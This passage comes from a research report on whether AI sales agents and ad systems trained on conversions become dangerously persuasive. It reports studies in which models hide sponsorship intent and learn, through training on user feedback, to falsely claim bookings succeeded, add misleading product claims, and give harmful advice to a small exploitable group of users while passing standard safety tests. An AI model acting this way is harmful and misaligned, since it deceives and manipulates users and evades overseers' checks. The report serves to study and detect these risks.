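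The labels and the warning gave no statistically significant protection. The measured drop was 5.7 points, but by a rough calculation the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but even a 12-point drop would leave sponsored books about twice as popular as in search. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, so the label helped the sponsor.

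The experiment doesn't show that labels fail on ChatGPT's current ads, because no group saw a labeled ad below a neutral answer. ChatGPT's labels separate an ad from an answer that is supposed to be independent. In the experiment, the label sat next to a book that the answer itself was promoting, so readers still had to discount everything the model wrote about that book and its rivals.

Without labels, only 22.3% of participants who talked to a persuading model reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the model was hiding its intent. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the model had promoted. Models that hid their intent toned down their descriptions and persuaded fewer people, but a sponsor who feared being caught could still do much better with them than with paid ranking.

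### How the models did it

The models made the unsponsored books sound dull. When told to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They added caveats and warnings to the other books much more often (by 55 percentage points), and more often tied the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 percentage points). They rarely gave outright false praise.

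Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book after conversations with more caveats about its rivals. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Readers already leaning toward the sponsored book may have prompted different replies.

A debater argues for one side to an audience that usually knows something about the other, but a shopping assistant describes every option, often to a shopper who has heard of none of them. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, so nearly everything they knew about the books came from the model. An ordinary salesperson might also do well if customers let them describe every competitor's product. Much of the 61.2% may therefore reflect the assistant's control over the comparison more than any unusual skill at changing minds.

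### Redirecting a choice or creating a desire?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and no two groups differed significantly. The results did not support Salvi and colleagues' prediction that people who used a chatbot would keep their books more often.

The models changed which book people picked but did not clearly make them more eager to have one. This is still worth a lot to a publisher, which earns the same from selling its novel even if that replaces a sale of another publisher's book. But steering people among five similar books is much weaker evidence of danger than creating a new desire would be.

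Participants cared very little about the outcome. The average book cost $7.40, but about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2 instead. This was close to choosing between two editions of *Emma*, where a small push has a large effect.

Salvi and colleagues instead argue that the models produced "genuine conviction", because people whom the AI had merely pressured should have swapped the book for cash more often. But all five books matched what the reader had asked for. Someone whom the model steered from one suitable thriller to another would lose nothing, so they would have no extra reason to take the dollar even if they felt no conviction. The result is still evidence against crude pressure that leaves people with a book they dislike.

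The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Most people who had kept their book kept it again. In the three groups whose models had tried to persuade them, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop of roughly one in seven. It fell by 3.2 points after paid ranking in chat and hardly at all after search. Some of those who changed their minds may have been annoyed at the deception rather than disappointed in the book.

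The null result also doesn't rule out smaller effects on desire. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 9.5 percentage points or more in the share of people who kept their book. A rise from 35% to 40% would increase sales by 14%, but the experiment would probably have missed it.

Telling the model to persuade gave sponsored books a push of about 1.5 on the logistic scale used earlier for voters, compared with about 0.065 for AdLlama's ads. There is little reason to expect the same push to work on committed voters, who already know the options and don't depend on one assistant to describe them. If it did carry over in full, a firm opponent's chance of choosing the other side would rise from 1.8% to 7.3%. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare five unfamiliar school board candidates is much more like the book buyers. An assistant that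 quietly favored one candidate might have a large effect on that person's choice without being an exceptional persuader.

A better test of whether sponsored advice creates desire would let people spend their own money or buy nothing, and would measure their total spending as well as the sponsor's share. Some participants would talk to a neutral assistant, and others to one that favors a sponsor. If 35% of people buy something after talking to the neutral assistant, detecting a rise to 40% would take about 1,500 people per group. Running the same test with loans or insurance would show whether the effect persists when people have a good reason to think hard. Salvi and colleagues list such higher-stakes purchases among the questions their experiment leaves open.

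## Do AI sales agents trained on real sales outsell people and general models?

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Javo, an AI agent trained on commercial conversations, outsold a general-purpose model by about a fifth and tied with human chat staff in a trial on 100 websites. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, founded the company that sells Javo, and several of his figures are inconsistent with each other. Better-established experiments have mostly found that AI sales agents do about as well as ordinary staff or somewhat worse. How well they sell seems to depend a lot on whether customers know they are talking to a machine.

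### How Javo learned to sell

Javo began as Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Tannenbaum's company had 4.6 million conversations in which someone wanted to buy, book or choose a provider. The training had three parts:

1. Imitation. The model read a conversation up to the point where the seller was about to reply, and learned to produce what the seller wrote next. The company used 1.65 million such examples.
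2. Preference pairs. The company collected 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in conversations. After one reply the customer moved toward a sale, for example by booking or saying they wanted to buy. After the other, the customer stalled or left.
3. Constraints. Another 34,000 examples taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims, to admit to being an AI and to hand over to a person on request.

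The preference pairs are the likeliest source of persuasive skill, because they reward whatever seemed to move customers along. Javo learned from them by direct preference optimization, the method Alibaba used for its product titles. Each reply gets a score

r = β · ln(π(reply)/π_ref(reply))

where π(reply) is the probability that the model in training would write that reply, π_ref(reply) is the same probability before this stage began, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. As with AdLlama's reward model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that the better reply in a pair beats the other. At the start both scores are zero, so the probability is 50%. Training raises it by shifting the model toward replies that came before progress and away from replies that came before a stall.

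But a reply that came before a sale didn't necessarily cause it. Suppose two customers ask a bookshop about delivery times. One seller answers and offers to add the book to the basket, and the customer buys. The other only explains the delivery options, and the customer leaves. The first customer may have decided to buy before asking, yet training would still favor the first seller's reply. Comparing similar points in conversations reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people don't always write down how keen they are. A customer who only said they wanted to buy also counted as progress.

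Tannenbaum also doesn't specify whether the sellers were people, AI assistants or both. If many were AI assistants, calling the training data "real sales" is an overstatement.

The company froze Javo's model on April 24, 2026, a week before the trial, and did not train it on new conversations during the trial. The results therefore can't show whether an agent that kept learning from its own sales would keep improving.

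### The trial

The 100 websites sold things like sofas, hotel stays and language courses. From May to September 2026, they randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo or an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to their own human chat staff.

The two AI agents had the same chat window, greeting, product search and basic instructions, and both introduced themselves as AI. The GPT-5.2 agent also got sales advice written by an experienced trainer. The design is good because visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything, so the people who chose to talk to each agent should have been alike.

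Tannenbaum's main measure is engaged conversion, the share of people who sent at least one message and then ordered, booked or became a promising sales lead. He reports these results:

- Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%) and conversions by 8.0%.
- Compared with the GPT-5.2 agent, Javo raised engaged conversion by 21.6% (16.9% to 26.3%) and revenue per visitor by 16.9%.
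- Compared with human staff, Javo's engaged conversion was 11.26% against 11.20%. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents and one with a person cost $3.40.

Customers did not seem worse off with Javo. They returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% with no agent, and made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors, compared with 0.20 with no agent. Auditors found banned pressure tactics, such as claiming that only two rooms were left when there were 14, in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of the GPT-5.2 agent's.

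The pressure figures are probably based on very few messages. The auditors randomly sampled 2,000 conversations with each agent, and the typical Javo conversation had eight messages. If half of those were Javo's, Javo's 0.01% is about one message, and the GPT-5.2 agent's 0.05% is about three. Both agents also had filters meant to block such tactics, so the rates don't measure what either model would have written without them.

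### Do the figures add up?

Tannenbaum claims no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval, although one appendix is titled *Deviations from the Registered Plan*. Readers therefore have to rely on the figures, some of which are odd.

The revenue figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent did worse than no agent at all. For every $100 visitors spend without an agent, they spend $110 with Javo, which is 16.9% more than they spend with the GPT-5.2 agent. That puts spending with the GPT-5.2 agent at about $94, a 6% loss, with a rough uncertainty range from a 12% loss to almost no change. An AI agent that reduces a shop's revenue by 6% would be an important finding, but Tannenbaum doesn't discuss it.

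The 16.9% difference in revenue is also hard to explain. Only about 8% of visitors sent a message, and the two agents looked identical until then, so almost all of the difference has to come from those visitors. If Javo raised their conversions by 21.6% and their orders were the usual size, those visitors would have to account for 78% of all revenue (0.169/0.216).

That share seems far too high. Tannenbaum planned the trial assuming that 2.2% of all visitors and 8% of engaged visitors would convert. Engaged visitors would then make up about 29% of conversions (0.08 × 0.08/0.022), and raising their conversions by 21.6% would add only about 6% to the total. Reaching 16.9% would also require Javo's customers to place orders about 30% larger.

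One wrong number could explain both puzzles. If Javo's real lead in revenue per visitor was about 6%, the GPT-5.2 agent would have raised revenue by 3–4% compared with no agent, which is believable. Before seeing the results, Tannenbaum expected a lead of 1–4%.

The group sizes are also strange. The plan gave the two AI agents equal shares of visitors at every site, but the engagement figures imply about 5.6 million visitors for Javo and 5.7 million for GPT-5.2. That gap is about 100,000, while chance would typically produce a gap of about 3,400 between groups of this size. Tannenbaum excluded some sessions at two sites where a consent banner had caused duplicate records, which may account for part of the gap. If the trial lost more visitors from one group than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable.

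Other discrepancies look more like carelessness. Tannenbaum calls Javo "non-inferior" to human staff, which requires ruling out a shortfall larger than a margin set in advance. He gives that margin as 10% in the methods and 7% in the results. Javo qualifies under either margin, because the confidence interval runs from 5.0% worse to 6.0% better. The comparison of revenue with and without an agent covers 85 sites, but the 8.2 million visitors stated for it match the total for all 100.

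The equal conversion rates for Javo and the human staff don't prove equal skill, because different kinds of people may have opened each chat window. The human window looked different from Javo's and didn't say it was an AI, and 5.8% of visitors wrote to it, compared with 8.1% for Javo. The staff were also ordinary employees working normal shifts, not the best salespeople available.

The 8.0% rise in conversions compared with no agent is easier to believe. Under Tannenbaum's planning assumptions, it amounts to about two extra conversions per 100 people who talked to Javo, which is close to the result of a better-established experiment.

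### What other trials found

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a large cross-border online retail platform. In September and October 2023, the platform ran an experiment on 44,614 customers who had asked for help before buying. Two-thirds got a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying that customer service was unavailable.

The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 28%. It raised the conversion rate by 1.3 percentage points from about 6%, but the average buyer did not spend detectably more. Returns did not increase in the following year, and ratings were, if anything, slightly better.

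Being refused help may have annoyed some customers in the control group, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents and found that it did about as well as they did. An AI that could pass difficult cases to a person sold 11.5% more than people working alone, though the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.1). Three of the five researchers had worked or consulted for the platform, so this study isn't fully independent either.

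The platform's other experiments show how sales can rise without persuasion. When an AI model rewrote customers' search queries so that the search engine could interpret them better, sales rose by 2.9%. Newer and less active customers tended to respond most to the AI tools, as one would expect if the tools mainly supplied missing information. But AI-written titles for Google ads did not raise sales, possibly because the model left out keywords that shoppers search for. Fang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the chatbot's information from the effect of its persuasion.

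A newer trial shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes an AI system that phones people who abandoned something halfway through in an app, or who seem likely to buy. In a two-week test, it raised immediate conversions by 21.5% among those who had abandoned something and by 32.6% among the likely buyers, compared with a scripted phone system. Its conversion rate was about 89% of that of human callers, but its lift over people who received no call was only about 60% of theirs.

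Those two percentages imply that most of the conversions would have happened without a call. For every 100 conversions that human callers get, the AI gets 89, and an equally large group that receives no calls produces 72 to 73. The human callers therefore add about 27 conversions and the AI about 16. A company that compared only conversion rates would think the AI was nearly as good as its staff.

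### What happens when customers know it is a machine?

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers got sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't reveal that they were bots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to slightly below the level of the inexperienced staff.

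Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The calls were highly structured, so the chatbot's sales skill is very unlikely to have differed much between the two conditions.

This penalty may have shrunk since 2019. Luo and colleagues found it was smaller for customers with experience of AI, who are surely much more common now. Javo introduced itself as an AI and still matched human staff, if Tannenbaum's figures are right. But Javo's customers chose to start a chat, whereas those in the 2019 experiment answered a call they hadn't asked for.

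Debt collection is a harder test of persuasion, because the borrower has to pay and gets nothing new in return. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used AI and human callers. In a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time, half got calls only from people. An AI called the other half for the first four days, and then people took over.

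By the end of those four days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, adjusted for how late each payment came. The gap shrank to 2 points within five days of people taking over and to 0.8 points by day 30. It barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1–2 points more likely to be late with each payment over the following year.

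Promises may explain part of the difference. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, improving the AI's wording would not fully close the gap.

The lender's rules allowed a second comparison, because debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) left normally stayed with the AI, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Compared with human callers, the AI collected 9 points less after a month and still about 5 points less after a year. In the long run it did worst with borrowers who had poor credit scores. These borrowers probably needed persuading, whereas a reminder may be enough for someone who forgot to pay.

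The system was primitive by current standards. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from scripts in an obviously synthetic voice. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and a modern voice model might do much better.

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which AI agents that didn't disclose that they were AI outperformed human debt collectors by 49–94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Taken with the 2019 experiment, this suggests that being recognized as a machine can hurt an AI's performance more than any lack of skill. The lenders and systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

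### What can simulated customers show?

Developers can test sales agents more cheaply on simulated customers. In SalesLLM, a benchmark that Tannenbaum used, a language model plays the customer for up to 20 rounds. Half of the score is for how well the seller did and half is for how ready the customer seemed to buy. On a scale from 0 to 10, Javo scored 7.01, human sellers with at least five years' experience scored 6.88, and the best general model scored 6.21.

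Comparing versions of the same model is most useful because it shows what training added. Javo's base model scored 5.73. Training it to imitate sellers raised the score to 6.51, and adding the preference pairs raised it to 7.13. Adding the constraint examples then lowered it to 7.01.

But the agent followed store rules much better with the constraints. On a separate test of retail customer service, Javo completed 73% of the tasks, and the version without constraints completed 58%. As with Baidu's ads, training only for sales produced a slightly better seller that was less trustworthy.

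Comparisons between models are less reliable. Tannenbaum reports that SalesLLM scored the same models with two simulated customers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.24. A model's score with one customer therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores with the other (0.24²). A high score may mostly show that a model suits one simulated customer. Javo did well with both, which is somewhat reassuring.

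Simulated customers can also be implausibly easy to persuade. In *SmartSalesBench* (2026), AI agents sell smartphones to 12 invented customers. Four of the five most successful pairings involved the same customer, a loyal Apple user worried about leaving Apple's system. She still bought 50.1% to 51.8% of the time, though few real Apple users would switch after one chat. Which of the four agents she met also made little difference. By contrast, a store manager agent trying to sell to a business owner succeeded just 16.8% of the time.

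Benchmarks like these can show whether an agent asks sensible questions, answers objections and follows the rules, but not how many real people would buy, because a simulated customer doesn't spend money or bear the consequences of buying. They are an even weaker guide to dangerous persuasion, since a model that learns to sell to another model may have found a weakness that people don't share.

### Better questions or more persuasive skill?

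Tannenbaum's team had an AI model label four sales behaviors in the trial's conversations, and people checked a sample of 600. The table shows the share of conversations with each behavior.

| Behavior | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
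| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo behaved much like the human staff, so training seems to have taught it the habits of a competent shop assistant rather than a new way of influencing people. The first two behaviors help match customers with products. The last prompts customers to act when they are already interested, much as the AI in the petition study got signatures mostly from existing supporters. Only resolving objections is close to changing someone's mind, and it partly involves finding the right fact in the catalog.

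These figures can't prove what caused the extra sales, because a customer who is eager to buy will also answer more questions and accept more suggestions. Tannenbaum (2026) acknowledges in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* that the trial did not identify the mechanism.

That follow-up paper also includes a small experiment that tests the effect of sales instructions alone. Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five invented product choices, with instructions to act first as a general assistant and then as a salesperson. The model proposed a concrete next step in two of the five cases as an assistant and in all five as a salesperson, but in each role it clearly chose the right product in only three. As a salesperson, it recommended a 24-month contract to a buyer who thought they might outgrow an office after six months.

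Five cases are too few to measure anything, but they illustrate the difference between pushing for a sale and finding the right product. General models can already push when given a few lines of instructions, as the sponsored-book experiment showed. If Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 is real, its training probably helped more with finding out what customers wanted than with pushing.

An AI system can increase sales substantially without making anyone more persuasive. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes one that follows sales calls and decides when to give up on unlikely buyers. It can raise expected sales by more than 30%, because salespeople spend the time they save on better prospects.

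Training on sales therefore seems mainly to teach agents to ask better questions, match products to customers better and be more willing to ask for the order. The return rates in both the Javo trial and the retail chatbot experiment fit this view, since people talked into buying things they didn't want would probably return more of them. This evidence is imperfect because people often don't bother to return cheap items.

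AI out-persuades champion debaters in the laboratory but usually only matches ordinary staff in shops. One likely reason is that shoppers often leave because of the price or because nothing suits them, and a better argument doesn't change either of those. Customers can also stop reading whenever they like, whereas researchers paid the laboratory participants to take part in a conversation.

A further trial could separate persuasion from skill at matching customers with products. Javo would question every customer and choose a product, and then either Javo or a general model would handle the rest of the conversation. If Javo still sold more, it would have some persuasive skill beyond choosing well. If about 10% of customers buy, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take about 58,000 conversations per group, roughly an eighth as many as each AI agent had in the original trial.

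## Which observations would show that commercial optimization is becoming dangerous?

The clearest warning would be a system trained to sell that changes people's minds about something it has never sold. Other observations would give some reason to worry, but most have an innocent explanation that someone would first have to rule out. The table ranks ten signs by how much each should raise an estimate of the danger.

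| Sign | Measurement and worrying result | Innocent explanation to exclude | Known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skill carries over to beliefs | A sales-trained copy changes more minds on an unfamiliar policy than an untrained copy | It only writes longer messages | No published test on people |
| 2. Success on costly decisions or with opponents | The agent moves people who first refused as strongly as undecided people | A discount, or one missing fact | General models do it in the laboratory; no clear test of sales-trained ones |
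| 3. Conversion reward for an assistant's answers | A brand appears in more answers once it starts advertising | The brand also improved its website | OpenAI says it keeps ads and answers separate |
| 4. Gains that don't shrink | Each training round adds as much lift as the last, with audience, price and placement fixed | Old ads wearing out | No published series of rounds |
| 5. Gains concentrated among vulnerable people | Most extra sales come from a small group who later regret them | That group needed the product most | Shown only with simulated users |
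| 6. Tactics experts can't explain | Experts can't reproduce the effect from their own explanation of it | A lucky winner | No confirmed case |
| 7. Regret | More returns, cancellations or complaints, or reversals once people learn of the influence | Annoyance at the advertising itself | Small reversals in the sponsored-book experiment |
| 8. Deception nobody instructed | False claims increase during training, despite instructions to be truthful | Ordinary mistakes, or an unreliable judge | Shown in small models with simulated audiences |
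| 9. Political or state clients | A campaign hires a sales-trained agent and pays it by results | The client wants targeting or cheap labor | No systematic evidence |
| 10. Lasting memory used for selling | Lift keeps growing as the system learns more about a person | Better matching of products to needs | ChatGPT uses memory to choose ads; no published lift |

A sign ranks high if a harmless system would rarely produce it. Uninstructed deception ranks only eighth, alarming as it sounds, because lying takes little skill and even small, unimpressive models learn to do it in training. Another case would justify fixing that system but would be weak evidence that it is unusually persuasive.

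A conversion reward for an assistant's answers ranks third even though it isn't evidence of persuasive skill. This is because general-purpose models already sell well when told to, as the sponsored-book experiment showed, and the reward would direct that ability at everyone who uses the assistant.

A consumer regulator might sensibly put regret and deception at the top, since a clumsy liar can cheat customers too.

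### Testing for growing skill

To find out whether gains continue, a company could train each new version of its AI ad writer on responses to the previous one. It would then test ads from all the versions at the same time on randomly chosen groups of people, with the same prices and ad positions. It should also include new human-written ads, to check whether version 5, for example, wins only because people have grown tired of version 1's style.

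Five rounds of optimization that each raised conversions by 5% would raise them by 28% in total. If the gain started at 5% and halved each round, the total would level off at about 10%. Telling these patterns apart requires large tests. If 2% of people convert, the usual rule of thumb gives about 310,000 people per version to detect a 5% relative gain, and about 1.25 million for a 2.5% gain.

The closest example of such a series comes from Baidu, where Wang and colleagues got one gain from imitation and a smaller one from reinforcement learning. Two gains from different methods are too few to show a trend.

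Tests on reluctant customers need to account for people's different starting points. Suppose a lender's agent raises loan acceptance among undecided customers from 50% to 60%, a push of about 0.4 on the logistic scale used earlier. The same push would raise acceptance among people who had at first refused from 5% to only about 7%. If their acceptance rose to 20% instead, the push would be nearly 1.6, and the agent would be much better at overcoming resistance than at helping people decide.

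The lender would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the agent offering a lower rate or telling people that they could repay early without a fee. Both groups should therefore get the same terms and the same fact sheet, and the lender should count only loans that customers still have after the cancellation period.

Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent Javo included some costly purchases, such as furniture from shops where the average order exceeded $500. He planned to compare cheaper and more expensive shops but reports no result for that comparison. On financial advice sites, Javo could only explain services and book consultations, so the trial doesn't show whether it could persuade anyone to invest.

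Tactics that nobody understands would worry many people because human reviewers couldn't screen for them. A good test would start with messages that had won two trials on different people, to weed out lucky winners. Experts would explain why each message worked and then write new messages based on the same idea. If the explanation is right, the new messages should do well too.

The experts should also do this with winning ads that people wrote. The research on campaign ads showed that professionals are not very good at explaining those either, so failure on the AI's ads alone would mean little. A large gap would be worrying, with experts able to reproduce the success of human ads but not of AI ones. The effective tactics researchers have identified so far are quite ordinary, such as giving more facts, asking customers what they need and adding caveats about rival products.

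### Do models learn to deceive without instructions?

El and Zou tested what happens when training rewards a model only for winning over an audience. They used two open models with eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The sales version of the experiment had four steps:

1. The model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two sales pitches for it.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different short biographies, commented on the pitches and chose one.
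3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o flagged those that misrepresented the product.

El and Zou did the same with statements by election candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

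The best-known results from this experiment combine figures from different training methods or models. El and Zou's summary puts a 6.3% rise in sales next to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the simpler method, after which Llama's pitches beat the untrained copy's in 56.3% of comparisons and deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the variant, after which Llama's pitches won 55.9% of comparisons. In the election results, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points of vote share with the method that produced that rise.

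The number of deceptive pitches was also small. The 14.0% rise means that GPT-4o flagged about 27 of 1,024 pitches after training, up from about 23 before, averaged over three judging passes. In two passes it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third, where the count rose from 18 to 28.

Some evidence still suggests a real effect. Misrepresentation rose in all eight sales comparisons, which covered both models, both training methods and two kinds of simulated audience. The clearest result is from social media, where the variant method increased Qwen's posts with false claims from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. But Llama's false posts decreased. When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with simple demographic profiles, election disinformation did not change on average, but populist rhetoric still rose.

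El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Training on simulated customers therefore made the pitches more appealing to real people, at least when they have no money at stake. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches as deceptive, so deception can't explain most of that gain. As in the British conversation experiments, false claims look more like a by-product of the training than the reason it worked.

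A company could check its own system by having people compare a random sample of messages from each training round with the product facts, without knowing which round each message came from. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of messages that contradict those facts would take about 1,200 messages per round. El and Zou's samples were slightly smaller, and most of the changes they were looking for were much smaller.

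### Harm that averages hide

A system may treat nearly everyone well and exploit a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can produce this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The process was a closed loop, in which each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the model.

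The simulated users wanted therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or answers to political questions. The researchers deliberately made the users' ratings exploitable. In the booking task, for example, the tool failed, but users couldn't see that and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

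Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some therapy users rewarded such advice, since it would be unrealistic for all of them to do so. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from clues in their profiles and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while answering the other 98% appropriately.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little in the therapy task, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

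Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Safety training improved some scores without removing the harmful behavior. Finding this problem would therefore require examining the model's conversations with the kinds of users it trained on, which outsiders usually can't do.

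No real person took part in these experiments, and the models learned from ratings rather than purchases. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback in the risky-choice task was unrealistic. The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit a small group that rewards bad advice, but not how many real customers would reward it. A lender or casino might well have 2% of customers who respond to encouragement and later regret it. The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they aren't limited to one small model.

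An average can easily hide a small group's regret. Suppose customers normally return 4% of a shop's orders, and a new sales agent raises that rate to 20% among the 2% of buyers who are vulnerable without changing it for the rest. The overall return rate rises only to about 4.3%. Such an agent would have passed Tannenbaum's trial, because the trial's safety limit allowed a rise of up to half a percentage point.

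Detecting the overall rise would take about 62,000 buyers per group. If the shop knew which buyers were vulnerable, it would need only about 66 of them per group, which it would find among 3,300 buyers. It could ask a random sample about debt, loneliness or recent bereavement before they shop, in a survey that the sales agent can't see. A rise among vulnerable buyers may be innocent, because people in trouble sometimes need a product more than others do, so the shop should ask them three months later whether they are glad they bought it.

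Researchers can also measure regret by telling people they were influenced and seeing whether they reverse their choice. When Salvi and colleagues did this in the sponsored-book experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points if a chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by 1.2 points after an ordinary search. The difference of about 4 points seems to come from the chatbot's part in the choice.

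The share also fell by 5.0 points among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels and a warning from the start, so surprise at hidden advertising can't easily explain all of the decline. Some of these people may not have paid attention to the labels or the warning, though. A 5-point drop is modest. It would be far more worrying if half the customers with a new loan wanted to cancel after learning how the agent had chosen its arguments.

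### Has the company changed what the system is for?

OpenAI described ChatGPT's ad system in more detail in October 2026. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model, the orchestrator, interprets what users want over several turns of conversation. The orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answers, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. OpenAI trained the orchestrator to consider an ad's value to the user before its value to the advertiser.

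If this description is right, training on conversions would improve the choice of ads without making ChatGPT's answers more persuasive. Outsiders could check whether advertising affects the answers by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a brand starts advertising. Suppose a mattress brand appears in 20% of answers before and 30% after, while similar brands that don't advertise go from 20% to 22%. The extra 8-point increase would need an explanation. Detecting a gap of that size takes only about 460 questions per group.

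An innocent explanation would be that the brand ran a wider campaign, which put its name on more of the web pages that ChatGPT reads. Comparing accounts that see ads with accounts that don't would help test this, provided both use the same model. But if OpenAI had rewarded the model for biased answers during training, the comparison could miss it, because ad-free users would get those answers too. Only someone who could inspect the training could rule that out.

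OpenAI's system can already rewrite ChatGPT ads to fit the conversation. OpenAI turned on this feature, called "creative enhancements", by default on October 30, 2026, though advertisers can opt out. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports that new versions can run without the advertiser's approval and that advertisers can't preview every one. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (2026) reports that the system may write a version in real time.

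None of these reports describes OpenAI training the rewriting system on clicks or purchases. OpenAI would have a commercial reason to do so, because most campaigns are now either priced by the click or optimized for outcomes such as purchases, according to Digiday. If it did, the results of ChatGPT's ads would feed back into the system's training, creating the kind of closed loop that changes how skillfully a system writes.

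Advertisers would have trouble noticing if the rewritten ads became manipulative. OpenAI's Vijaye Raji said advertisers should not expect reports on the conversations behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' privacy, but if an advertiser's sales doubled, OpenAI would be the only company able to find out which words had caused the increase and which users they had persuaded.

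ChatGPT already uses its memory of past chats to choose ads, though OpenAI says it considers only nonsensitive information. In AdExchanger's example, someone planning a trip to Yosemite mentioned in an earlier chat that they had booked a place to stay, so ChatGPT might show them an ad for hiking shoes instead of a hotel. Most people would probably find that helpful.

OpenAI could test whether memory helps buyers or pressures them by ignoring past chats for a random half of the people who had agreed to their use. Higher sales with memory would be harmless if those buyers were at least as satisfied as buyers without it. The increase would be worrying if it kept growing over years of chats and came mainly from people buying when they were upset. The laboratory studies that found little benefit from personal data can't rule this out, because their models had only a few facts about each person.

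Political use is the hardest change to observe, because campaigns and governments rarely publish their contracts for it. The studies described so far did not look for such contracts, so the lack of a known case means little. A contract alone would also be weak evidence, since a campaign might only want help finding its supporters. A contract that paid for each changed opinion, with the changes confirmed by a randomized test, would be much stronger evidence.

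OpenAI keeps ads out of political conversations, and its systems rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. They also trained the two open models on election material without needing any company's permission, so a determined campaign could do the same.

### A worked case

The Javo trial is an example of how to weigh several signs together, because two were present, at least in part, and one was absent. Javo outsold a general model when both had the same interface, prices and basic instructions, although one round of training can't show whether the gains would continue. Some of the sites also sold expensive things. There was no sign of regret, since returns did not rise and customers canceled 11.9% of bookings with an agent, compared with 12.2% without one.

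Suppose an observer starts with a 5% chance that Javo has general persuasive skill, as in the earlier example of updating beliefs. The likelihoods here are again invented:

- The controlled sales gain is four times as likely if Javo has the skill, which raises the estimate to 17%.
- Success on sites with costly goods is one and a half times as likely, which raises it to 24%. The factor is small because people who ask about a sofa usually want one already.
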